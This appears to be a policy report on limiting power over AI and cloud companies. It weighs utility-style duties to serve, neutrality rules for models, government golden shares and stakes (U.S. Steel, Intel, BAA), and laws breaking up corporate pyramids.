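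The law was weak for two decades. In 1897, the Supreme Court ruled that the commission in charge had no power to set rates. Congress strengthened the ban on rebates in 1903 and gave the commission power to set maximum rates in 1906. A judge fined a Standard Oil company $29 million in 1907 for taking rebates, but an appeals court overturned the fine the next year. Officials could enforce equal treatment only if they could discover what each customer really paid, and railways could hide favours in many ways.

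American utilities had a duty to serve, but they generally did not have to build lines to distant farms at their own expense. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity but only about one in ten farms, and much of the countryside got power only after the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives. Similarly, a cloud company with a duty to serve might not have to buy more chips for customers still waiting for capacity.

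The most recent American experiment was net neutrality, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content and from selling faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, before an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Opponents point out that the repeal did not lead to widespread blocking. Supporters can reply that California and other states soon passed their own rules. The episode is poor evidence on whether the duty was needed, but it suggests that Congress would have to write a duty for AI into law if it wanted companies to base their plans on it.

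### Ramzanali's blueprint for the cloud

*How to Regulate the Cloud* proposes regulating differences in how cloud companies treat customers, but not the level of prices. A cloud company could not discriminate in access, price or quality between similar customers seeking lawful and reasonable use of its services. It would have to publish its policies on prices, on refusing service and on which customers get priority when capacity is short.

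Ramzanali also lists practices to ban. The most important for AI laboratories is reserving scarce supply for preferred customers. He cites an example from the FTC's study of AI partnerships, in which a cloud company gave a large AI partner priority over a start-up that also needed scarce chips. He would also ban using customers' private data to copy their products, and bundling cloud services with unrelated products. For example, Amazon reportedly agreed to carry the HBO Max app on its television devices only if the app's owner, WarnerMedia, extended its cloud contract.

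The ban on "committed spend" discounts is more contentious. Suppose a customer has promised to spend $10 million with Amazon this year in return for lower prices, and has spent $7 million. It will owe the other $3 million whether or not it uses the services, so a competitor would have to offer the remaining work almost free to win it. The discount locks the customer in but also saves it money, and a ban could raise many businesses' bills before competition brought them down. Ramzanali would also ban cloud credits, which give customers free computing. The same trade-off applies to them, and many start-ups rely on them.

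Cloud companies would have to drop the "egress fees" they often charge customers for moving their data out, which would make it easier to leave. An agency would decide which services must work together across different clouds, using open standards where they exist. The blueprint also includes structural separation, limits on foreign ownership and checks on customers' identities.

The rules would apply to cloud companies of every size but exempt a company's use of its own computers. Ramzanali chose this exemption because it is easier to administer and he does not think such computers distort the market. He acknowledges that developers could still integrate by building their own data centres, as Meta does. The exemption is sensible in a law about competition in cloud services, but it is a large gap in one about control over AI, because Meta could assemble as much compute as it liked without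 having to give anyone else access to it.

The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes a dedicated regulator that would audit cloud companies, test how they cope with failures and make their services accessible to everyone on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms". This plan is closer to traditional utility regulation, because the regulator would have to look at the level of prices as well as the differences between them to judge whether terms are fair. The plan also calls for separation and some publicly funded compute. Much of its purpose is to keep hospitals, banks and governments running if a cloud company fails, which is a different problem from the power of the company's owners.

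### Neutrality for AI models

A start-up can depend on a laboratory's model as heavily as on a cloud company's chips. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises *AI Neutrality* (January 2026), in which Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can decide which of the start-ups that build on their models succeed and which fail. They recommend a requirement similar to net neutrality.

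The accelerator's example is Windsurf, a coding-tool company. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of compute. Cursor, a competing coding tool, kept its access.

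A neutrality rule would have required Anthropic to justify treating Windsurf and Cursor differently. A shortage of compute would probably not have justified it, because Anthropic could have cut both companies' supply in proportion. It is harder to decide whether a laboratory may refuse a customer because a competitor is about to buy it. Most businesses may do so, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in not supplying OpenAI. But a laboratory that can cut off any customer a competitor buys also has some power over acquisitions.

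The harm was limited. Windsurf could still get Claude through other suppliers, though less conveniently. OpenAI's purchase was not completed, and Windsurf regained its access after another company bought it in July. The example shows that a laboratory can disrupt a dependent business within days, but not how often laboratories use this power or how many start-ups avoid competing with their suppliers for fear of it.

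A duty to serve also has to allow safety restrictions. A laboratory might deliberately discriminate among customers by giving a model that is good at hacking only to security teams it has vetted. The blueprint's wording for the cloud, which protects "lawful and reasonable use", would allow some refusals of this kind. It would also let a laboratory use safety as an excuse to turn away a competitor, so a regulator would need enough expertise to tell real safety reasons from false ones.

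### The European and British cloud inquiries

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating cloud companies. Its Digital Markets Act places fixed obligations on "gatekeepers", large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services did not meet the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The European Commission therefore investigated them individually from November 2025 and designated both as gatekeepers on 8 December 2026.

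The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the reasons for the designation. Amazon and Microsoft are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Their proprietary technology makes it difficult for customers to switch, and their investments in AI reinforce their position. They have six months to comply with the Act.

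The law will stop them from restricting switching and from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. But its general duty to offer businesses fair and non-discriminatory access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, not cloud services, so a laboratory that Amazon refused to supply with chips could not rely on it. Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks* reports that the Commission is still considering whether the cloud market needs further rules. A separate EU law, the Data Act, will end switching fees from 2027, according to Tech Policy Press.

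Britain has relied on voluntary steps by cloud companies. In July 2025, an investigation by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, each with up to 40% of British spending on cloud services. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board chose voluntary steps instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the companies offered. They would drop egress fees for customers who switch, reduce them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

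The decision divided people close to the inquiry. In Tech Policy Press' *How the UK Retreated on Cloud*, the Open Markets Institute complains that the CMA negotiated the commitments in private and obtained "no binding requirements" from Amazon. The article also reports that the inquiry's chair had resigned a month earlier over the slow pace of reform. Yet The Stack quotes Kip Meek, the inquiry's former chair, calling the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", partly because voluntary steps reduce the risk of unintended consequences.

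By October, AWS and Microsoft had both made the direct connections, starting with Google, and had dropped the fees for customers who leave (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds. It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

The voluntary steps did not address the clearest case of discrimination the inquiry found. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than customers of its own cloud, which makes the software more expensive to run on competing clouds. The CMA saw no material progress on this, and in May it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. It has proposed strategic market status for that business and must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). If it goes ahead,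 it will also look at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says its products are open to others.

The British and European measures mostly help businesses switch cloud providers. Neither authority has set a price for compute or told a cloud company how to divide scarce chips among AI laboratories.

### Falling prices and the case against regulation

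Critics of utility regulation say the market already works. Amazon cut the price of renting some Nvidia chips by up to 45% in June 2025. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of language model performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Amazon's share of the cloud market has shrunk as Google's has grown, and new companies such as CoreWeave have become large suppliers. Amazon also argues that it competes with companies' own servers, which it says still account for about 85% of IT spending.

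The critics can also point to deregulation. Congress deregulated most railway rates in 1980, and over the next two decades average rates fell by about half after inflation. The United States also stopped regulating air fares decades ago. By Ramzanali's own figures, the three largest American airlines have 63% of their market, close to the 66% that the three largest cloud companies had in late 2024.

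Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. Suppose customers buy 10 − P units at a price of P dollars, and the cost per unit falls from $4 to $2. Competing companies would cut the price from $4 to $2. A monopolist would cut it from $7 to $6, and its margin per unit would rise from $3 to $4. Margins are therefore better evidence of competition than falling prices. Ramzanali, citing a study by the British regulator Ofcom among others, reports that the large cloud companies' margins remain well above what regulators expect in a competitive market, although the cost of computing has fallen. Amazon's prices have not always fallen, either, and in January 2026 it raised the price of some reserved AI chips by about 15%.

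The critics have a good case against setting rates for cloud services and models. The evidence from electricity suggests that commissions might not lower prices much and could encourage companies to buy more compute. But lower prices would not resolve complaints like that of Windsurf, which lost access to a model it was willing to pay for.

### Which duties limit power over others

Price rules stop a company from overcharging its customers. Other utility duties limit its ability to decide which customers can operate. The table shows how much each rule or duty would constrain an AI or cloud company.

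| Duty | Effect on power over customers | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Charge approved rates | Small | Delay or refuse service, and buy more chips at customers' expense |
| Treat similar customers alike | Large when chips are scarce | Raise the price for everyone, including its own laboratory |
| Serve all comers | Large, since it can't cut off a customer without good reason | Keep its best models off the market |
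| Let customers move their data and work | Moderate, and small if other suppliers have no spare chips | Favour its own services in other ways |
| Get approval for new capacity | Indirect, since it limits the company's size | Use the compute it already has as it likes |

A company can easily get around an equal-treatment rule if it is also its own customer. Suppose a cloud company doubles its price for everyone from $2 to $4 per chip-hour. Its own laboratory pays the extra $2 to its parent, so the group loses nothing on those chips, while an independent laboratory is $2 worse off for every chip-hour it buys. A regulator could respond by controlling the price, which brings back the difficulties of setting rates, or by separating the laboratory from the cloud business. Price rules can therefore be necessary to make a duty to serve work, even though they do little on their own to limit power.

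The duties to customers also cover only what a laboratory sells. If a laboratory uses 60% of its compute for its own research and 40% to serve other businesses, a non-discrimination duty applies only to the 40%. If the duty becomes a burden, the laboratory can sell less and use more itself. It also has no duty to give anyone access to a model it has never put on sale, so neutrality rules could encourage laboratories to keep their best models private.

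Approval of new capacity is the only traditional utility power in the table that would reach compute a company keeps for itself. A commission that can refuse a power station could in principle refuse a data centre, and that power would work much like a compute cap. Ramzanali's six policies for the cloud do not include it. Electricity commissions used it mainly to prevent waste, and it often protected existing companies from new ones. An AI commission that approved data centres one by one could likewise protect today's largest data-centre owners from new competitors.

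None of these duties affects who holds the votes in a company. State commissions approved electricity rates throughout the 1920s, but a few holding companies still gained control of much of the industry with little money of their own. Congress had to pass a separate law in 1935 to break them up.

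## Case studies of golden shares and government stakes

Besides regulating a company as a utility, a government can limit the power of its owners by holding shares in it. The government's power then depends more on the rights its shares carry than on how many it has. The United States holds a single share in U.S. Steel that lets it stop the company from moving its headquarters. It holds about 10% of Intel but has agreed to vote as Intel's board recommends on nearly everything.

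### How a golden share works

A golden share is a special class of stock, often a single share, whose holder can veto certain company decisions. The company's charter, which sets out shareholders' rights, creates the share and lists those decisions. Parliaments can also create such rights by statute, as Germany's did for Volkswagen, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (2025).

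The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) reproduces the rules for Belgium's golden share in SNTC, a pipeline company. SNTC had to notify the energy minister before it sold its pipelines, pledged them as security or changed their use. The minister then had 21 days to object if the plan harmed the national interest in energy. He could also appoint two non-voting representatives to the board. Within four working days of a board decision, they could ask him to annul it as contrary to energy policy. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless he annulled it within another eight working days.

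Belgium's special rights lasted only as long as the state owned the share, and the state needed the legislature's permission to transfer it. Other golden shares expire on a set date, but a government can give one up early. Britain gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar in 1989, which allowed Ford to buy the company.

An ordinary minority stake works very differently from a golden share. Suppose an AI company has 100 shares with one vote each, and the founder, who holds 60, wants to sell a data centre to a foreign buyer. A government with ten ordinary shares gets a tenth of any dividends, but the founder can outvote it. If it instead has a golden share covering data centre sales, it may get no dividends, but it can block the sale even if every other shareholder is in favour.

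The founder still chooses the directors and decides everything the clause leaves out. The government can use its veto to block the sale, but not to make the company rent the data centre to a competitor. The charter also has to protect the golden share, usually by requiring its holder's consent to any change in its rights, because otherwise the founder might be able to vote to remove the clause.

### British privatisations and the European court

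Margaret Thatcher's government made golden shares common in the 1980s, when it sold state companies but wanted a say in who took them over. It kept one in BAA, the owner of Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted airports, when it privatised the company in 1987. BAA needed the government's consent to sell certain airports or wind itself up, and a share cap barred any investor, British or foreign, from holding more than 15% of its voting shares.

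The government used its power over BAA once. In 1991, ministers refused a request from Michael Ashcroft's company ADT to increase its 15% stake, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. In 2003, Britain still had golden shares in 24 other companies, including the defence company BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce. It had already given up its golden share in BT and dropped the limits on total foreign ownership of BAE and Rolls-Royce.

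The European Commission took several governments to court, arguing that golden shares deterred investors from other member states. In May 2003, the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain over BAA and against Spain over its powers in companies such as Telefónica and Repsol. According to the court's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), a government may require advance approval to protect a strategic or public service, but it must use objective criteria that companies know beforehand, and anyone affected must be able to go to court. Spain's law gave officials very broad discretion and gave judges no precise standard for reviewing their decisions. The court rejected Britain's argument that its share was a matter of private company law. Britain had not tried to justify the share on public-interest grounds.

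Belgium had won its golden share case a year earlier. According to Verfassungsblog, its golden shares covered only specific decisions, and the government had to give reasons that a court could review. The Belgian government told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used the powers. A European government that wanted a veto over transfers of model weights would probably need a similar design, with a short list of decisions and published criteria.

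Verfassungsblog also argues that investors demand a discount on shares in companies that a government can control in this way, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. BAA's share price rose by less than 2% when the court struck down the golden share. Removing a large discount should have raised the price more, which suggests that the discount was small. This evidence is weak, because investors may have expected the ruling after the cases of 2002, and analysts thought a bidder would still need the government's goodwill.

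The effect on ownership is clearer. Britain changed the rules in July 2004, and the Commission closed the case that October, according to European Sources Online. In 2006, a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA outright, which the 15% cap would have prevented.

### China's stakes in internet companies

The Chinese government has taken small stakes, known as special management shares, in companies that run much of the country's internet. Fortune (2025) lists the social network Weibo, the video platform Kuaishou and units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In 2021, a state-backed fund took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The board seat is the valuable part of the deal, because a 1% stake brings in little money.

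These companies do not routinely publish what the state's directors have opposed, so it is hard to know how often officials have used a veto. It is just as hard to separate the effect of the shares from that of the government's other powers. In November 2020, Chinese regulators did not need a golden share to stop Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from selling more than $34 billion of shares two days before they were due to start trading. A state director may still help the government by learning of a company's plan before it is carried out.

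Russia's arrangement with the search company Yandex went further than Belgium's, which only let a minister undo particular decisions. In 2019, Yandex gave a golden share to a "Public Interest Foundation", which could temporarily replace the company's managers. Fortune reports that outside observers saw the foundation as a proxy for the government.

### The US Steel veto

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for threats to national security, could not agree on a remedy and left the decision to President Biden, who blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump allowed the purchase in June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. As part of the deal, U.S. Steel issued a golden share to the government.

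Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list its powers. The government can appoint one independent director and can block:

- cuts to the investment Nippon promised, about $11 billion by 2028
- a change of the company's name, headquarters or country of incorporation
- transfers of production or jobs out of the United States
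- large purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions to close or idle plants, and some on trade, pay and foreign supplies

The golden share in U.S. Steel pays no dividends, and the government can't sell it. Trump or someone he designates exercises its powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments do so under any other president, according to the Associated Press' *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in U.S. Steel buyout* (2025). In November, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) gave the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and made David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, the government's director. The share has no end date, but the protection for the Granite City plant in Illinois expires in 2027, and the protection for the other plants expires in 2035.

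Governments have long attached conditions to foreign takeovers, including vetoes over plant closures. Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025) explains that the government would ordinarily enforce such conditions with fines or other remedies after a company broke them. U.S. Steel's charter instead makes an action that requires consent void from the start if the company takes it without that consent, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

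The first test of the golden share came within three months, in September 2025, when U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that it would stop processing steel there but keep paying them. Paoli (2025) reports in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and told him that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

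*Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* counts this as a use of the veto. The White House described it as a threat to use the veto, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). If the White House is right, a count of formal vetoes would miss the episode, even though the golden share changed what the company did. Such counts may also understate the effect of older golden shares with few recorded vetoes, since companies can drop a plan once they hear that a minister objects.

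U.S. Steel's share price can't show what the veto cost, because Nippon bought all the ordinary shares. Nippon paid the $55 a share it had offered before the golden share existed, so it evidently still thought the purchase worthwhile. The veto's effect on the plant is also uncertain. In December 2025, U.S. Steel decided to restart an idle blast furnace at Granite City and hired about 400 people to run it. AIST's *U. S. Steel Resumes Operations on Granite City Works’ Blast Furnace B* (2026) reports that the company cited customer demand. Perhaps the government had prevented a mistake, but it had also doubled tariffs on imported steel to 50% in June, which made American steel easier to sell.

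The *Harvard Law Review* article defends the share as more flexible than fixed conditions, because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular decision. It also predicts little interference from courts, because the law bars them from reviewing the president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. American law thus permits much of the discretion that made Spain's rules unlawful in Europe.

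The government could demand this share only because a foreign company wanted to buy U.S. Steel. If an AI laboratory had no foreign investors, CFIUS would have no deal to review. The government would need the laboratory's agreement or a new law to obtain a golden share in it.

### Intel and the quantum-computing companies

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in federal grants that Intel was due to receive. The agreement gave the government very little control, although Trump announced that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL". The government received no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters.

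A passive stake of this kind can make the existing managers harder to remove. Suppose other investors want to replace Intel's directors, everyone votes, and the government holds 10 of every 100 votes and has to support the board. The investors need more than 50 votes but can get them only from the remaining 90, so they have to win about 56% of those. If the government didn't vote, they would need just over half of the 90.

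One part of the deal did give the government some influence over whether Intel kept control of its factories. If Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business fell below 51% within five years, the government could buy about another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. This makes giving up control costly for shareholders, especially when the share price is high, but doesn't forbid it.

The government therefore had no veto at Intel. Before it took its stake, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan kept his job, and the government and Intel announced the deal two weeks after Trump's demand. In March 2026, an Intel shareholder sued Tan and Lutnick, among others, in Delaware, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes*.

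Intel's shares rose by nearly 400% in less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. That would make the government's stake worth more than $40 billion. Other chipmakers' shares also rose strongly, so the gain is not evidence that the government improved the company. LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, calls the arrangement "corporate capture" that entrenches an established company and weakens the state's ability to direct the economy. The government's voting promise supports the claim about entrenchment, since it gives Intel's board a large block of friendly votes.

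The Intel deal was one of many. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, counted direct federal stakes in 12 private companies by February. In May, the government announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, including Rigetti, Quantinuum and GlobalFoundries. Quantum computers can do some calculations far faster than ordinary ones, and a powerful enough machine could break much of the encryption that protects the internet.

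The tax law professor Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, suspects that the government wants control over this technology more than a financial return. Ordinary shares would be a poor way to get that control. If the quantum stakes are as passive as the Intel stake, the government could not use them to stop a company from selling a code-breaking machine, but it could use export controls. The stakes are also too recent to show much about the companies' value or conduct.

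### OpenAI's 5% and a golden share for AI

Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly discussed such a plan with officials for more than a year. The company would donate 1 to 5% of its equity to a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

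In early July, Axios described the talks about a 5% stake as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other laboratories to give similar stakes, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not joined the talks. No agreement appears to have followed.

A 5% government stake in ordinary shares would do little to limit control over OpenAI. If the company issued new shares for it, the OpenAI Foundation's holding would fall from about 26% to 24.7%, but the Foundation would still appoint every director. The government had much more power as a regulator, because in July the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly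 as insurance against regulation.

Avi-Yonah argues that if the government takes stakes in AI companies, those stakes should include a golden share in each. He is responding to Bearer-Friend and Polcz's equity tax, the basis of Senator Sanders's bill. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise cash, and each sale would reduce its stake. He thinks the greater benefit of public ownership is the power to regulate, which the equity tax would provide only in a limited form.

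His main reason is national security. He points to Mythos, a model that Anthropic shared with its largest competitors because it could hack into their software. He argues that a government willing to take stakes in quantum-computing companies should also want control over AI, which he considers at least as dangerous. He also says that a golden share may not be enough and that AI might need the kind of utility regulation developed for railways and electricity.

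Avi-Yonah does not list the decisions his golden share would cover, though its effect would depend almost entirely on them. The table gives some possibilities.

| Decision that needs consent | What the government could stop | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company or a majority of its votes | A takeover by an unwelcome buyer | Leave control with its present owners |
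| Transfer of model weights | A sale or licence to another company | Run the model itself |
| Release of a new model | Public access to a dangerous system | Use the model internally |
| Purchase or rental of compute above a set amount | Further growth in compute | Use what it already has |
| Issue of nonvoting shares | A founder's attempt to raise money without losing votes | Borrow, or spend its profits |

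A veto over compute would work like a compute cap on one company, except that the government could relax it case by case. A veto over releases might concentrate power, because a company that can't sell its best model could remain the only one to use it. Avi-Yonah's proposal could therefore limit or strengthen control over AI, depending on which decisions the charter lets the government veto.

Some features of the US Steel share would also work less well for AI. A rule that voids unauthorised acts can undo the sale of a steelworks, because the buyer can give it back, but not a transfer of model weights, because the recipient may have copied them. Belgium's 21-day review would be too slow for choices a laboratory makes every day, such as which training run gets more chips, so the government would have to set limits in advance and find a way to check that the laboratory follows them.

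A government would also have to choose the right company. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that the veto in the Nippon Steel deal covers only Nippon's American business. A golden share in xAI alone might similarly not cover the data centres owned by its parent, SpaceX.

### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to regulate it gently. Suppose a laboratory is worth $1 trillion, and delaying a risky model by three months would reduce its value by $20 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $1 billion from the delay, and one with a 50% stake would lose $10 billion. A government with only a golden share that carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds would lose nothing on that share, so it would avoid this conflict of interest.

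The corporate tax already gives the government some financial interest in companies' profits. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who compares the tax to a partnership in which the government takes 21% of profits and bears part of the losses through later deductions. But the tax gives the government little reason to prefer one company to another. If a delay moved $1 billion of taxable profit from OpenAI to Anthropic, tax revenue would stay about the same, whereas a government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money. Equal stakes in all the leading laboratories would remove most of the incentive to favor one company, though the government would still gain from treating the whole industry leniently.

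R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that state ownership reliably leads to stagnation and favouritism. One of its examples is Deutsche Telekom, which Germany began to privatise in 1996 while keeping a large stake. R Street blames that stake for Germany's slow move to broadband, arguing that it gave the company more reason to seek political protection than to replace its copper network. In 2007, Germany passed a law that shielded the company's new high-speed network from rules on giving competitors access, and the European Court of Justice later ruled that this broke EU law.

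R Street's comparison of broadband in Germany and Scandinavia is less convincing, because the Norwegian state owned more than half of Telenor, Norway's main telephone company, and the Swedish state was the largest shareholder in Sweden's. State ownership alone therefore can't explain Germany's delay.

At Airbus, another of R Street's examples, France and Germany argued over whose workers should lose their jobs after the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006. The chief executive called political interference "a poison". But R Street acknowledges that Airbus also broke Boeing's dominance of the market for large airliners. On the other side of the argument, Avi-Yonah cites TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and has had strong support from Taiwan's government since its creation in 1987. People on different sides chose these examples, so they show that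 companies with state involvement can do well or badly, but not which is more common.

R Street describes all three of its European cases as involving golden shares, though the governments mostly relied on ordinary stakes. Its third case, Renault, shows that an ordinary minority stake can work as a veto when a decision needs much more than half the votes. In 2015, shareholders were due to vote on a proposal to keep one vote per share, which would have stopped the French state from gaining double votes as a long-term investor. The state raised its stake from 15% to almost 20% and defeated the proposal, which needed a two-thirds majority. At Intel, the US government mostly gave up the possibility of such a veto by promising to vote with the board.

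Congress could make the rules for public stakes clearer than they were at Intel. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a fund created by law would be more transparent and would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, former officials who ran the government's chip subsidies, ask whether officials who set chip policy would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders", a problem that such rules might not remove.

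A golden share that pays the government nothing can still create a political conflict of interest. Kimmitt, who exercises the veto over U.S. Steel, also heads the agency that investigates whether foreign steelmakers sell too cheaply in the United States. Its findings can lead to tariffs that help U.S. Steel. He doesn't earn money from the company's success, but his government has promised to keep its plants open, which is easier if the company is profitable. A government with a veto over AI laboratories could face similar pressure to protect companies whose decisions it had approved. Congress could give the golden share to an agency that neither regulates nor buys AI, but that agency would need enough expertise to judge the laboratories' claims independently.

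## Statutes and bills that limit or transfer shareholder votes

A golden share lets a government block some decisions but leaves the founder's votes unchanged. Legislators can also limit how owners accumulate votes, or can transfer votes to the state. The United States in 1935 and Israel in 2013 passed laws against owners who used little of their own money to control long chains of companies. A bill in the US Senate would give a public fund half the votes in every large AI company.

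### How a pyramid multiplies control

Economists call such a chain a pyramid. Each company owns a controlling stake in the next, and outside investors own the rest. Suppose a founder puts $1 billion into a holding company and the public pays about the same amount for slightly less than half of its shares. She now controls $2 billion. The holding company spends it all on just over half the shares of a second company, which therefore has about $4 billion, and the second company does the same with a third company.

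Borrowing speeds this up. If every company also raises half its money by selling bonds, which carry no votes, a controlling stake costs only a quarter of the company's capital.

| Layers | Capital that $1 billion controls, with shares only | Capital it controls if companies borrow half their money | Founder's claim on the last company's dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $4 billion | 50% |
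| 2 | $4 billion | $16 billion | 25% |
| 3 | $8 billion | $64 billion | 12.5% |
| 4 | $16 billion | $256 billion | 6.25% |

In general, someone who holds a fraction s of the shares at each of n layers is entitled to only sⁿ of the last company's dividends but can still decide what it does. This gap between her control and her share of the dividends gives her a reason to misuse that control. If the fourth company overpays by $100 million for something it buys from her, she gains $100 million and bears only $6.25 million of the loss.

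### The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's privately owned electricity industry. State commissions set each local power company's rates but had little authority over a parent company in another state, which could charge the local company inflated fees for engineering and management. Samuel Insull's group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

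Under the 1935 Act, a company with 10% of the votes in a gas or electricity utility generally counted as a holding company and had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress set the figure far below half because a small block of votes can control a company whose other shareholders are scattered. The SEC had to limit each group to one connected system of utilities, with some exceptions, and allow at most two levels of holding company above a local utility. It also had to end arrangements that distributed voting power unfairly among investors.

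The industry fought the law in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the main break-up powers until 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Many complied by selling their utilities or distributing the utilities' shares to their own shareholders. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

Historians disagree about how much of the change the Act caused. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2019) uses hand-collected ownership records to follow American business groups from 1926 to 1950. Large pyramids were common in the 1930s and had mostly disappeared by 1950. The study links their decline to the 1935 Act, higher estate taxes, a 1940 law on investment companies and a new tax on dividends that one company pays to another. In *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, Bank and Cheffins (2010) argue that the dividend tax contributed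 little to the decline. They argue that pyramids were rare outside the utility industry, where the 1935 Act ordered them broken up.

The dividend tax at first took only one or two percent at each layer, which seems too little to make anyone give up control of an industry. The evidence that the Act worked for utilities is much stronger, because the SEC ordered specific companies to separate and they did.

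It is less clear whether investors gained. Mahoney (2012) studied share prices in *The Public Utility Pyramids* and doubts that the pyramids were robbing small shareholders. If he is right, this weakens the financial case for the law but not the case about power, since a holding company that treats its investors well still controls the electricity supply of several states. The Act changed who controlled the local utilities, but they remained monopolies, and it left their prices to the state commissions.

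### Israel's concentration law of 2013

Around 2010, some 20 business groups, nearly all family-run, controlled about a quarter of Israel's listed companies and roughly half of the stock market's value. Large protests in 2011 over the cost of living made this a political issue, and in December 2013 parliament passed a law to promote competition and reduce concentration.

The law limits new pyramids to two layers of companies that have sold shares or bonds to the public. Existing groups had four years to reduce their layers to three and six years to reduce them to two. The law also stops one owner from controlling both a large financial company and a large company in another industry. The energy group Delek therefore sold control of the insurer Phoenix in 2019.

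*Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) compares Israel's reform with those of the United States, Japan and South Korea. South Korea's family groups survived decades of rules on their shareholdings, whereas most of Israel's tall pyramids had disappeared by the deadline. Some would have disappeared without the law. IDB, the best-known group, had borrowed too much, and a court transferred control of it to new owners around the time the law passed. This also makes it hard to tell how the law affected prices or growth.

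IDB's new owner, Eduardo Elsztain, also showed how to comply without giving up control. In 2017, IDB sold its controlling stake in Discount Investment, the company below it, to another company he controlled. IDB and Discount Investment were then side by side under Elsztain instead of one above the other, which satisfied the limit on layers. He had to hold the stake differently, so the law made control more expensive, but it did not limit how much one person could control.

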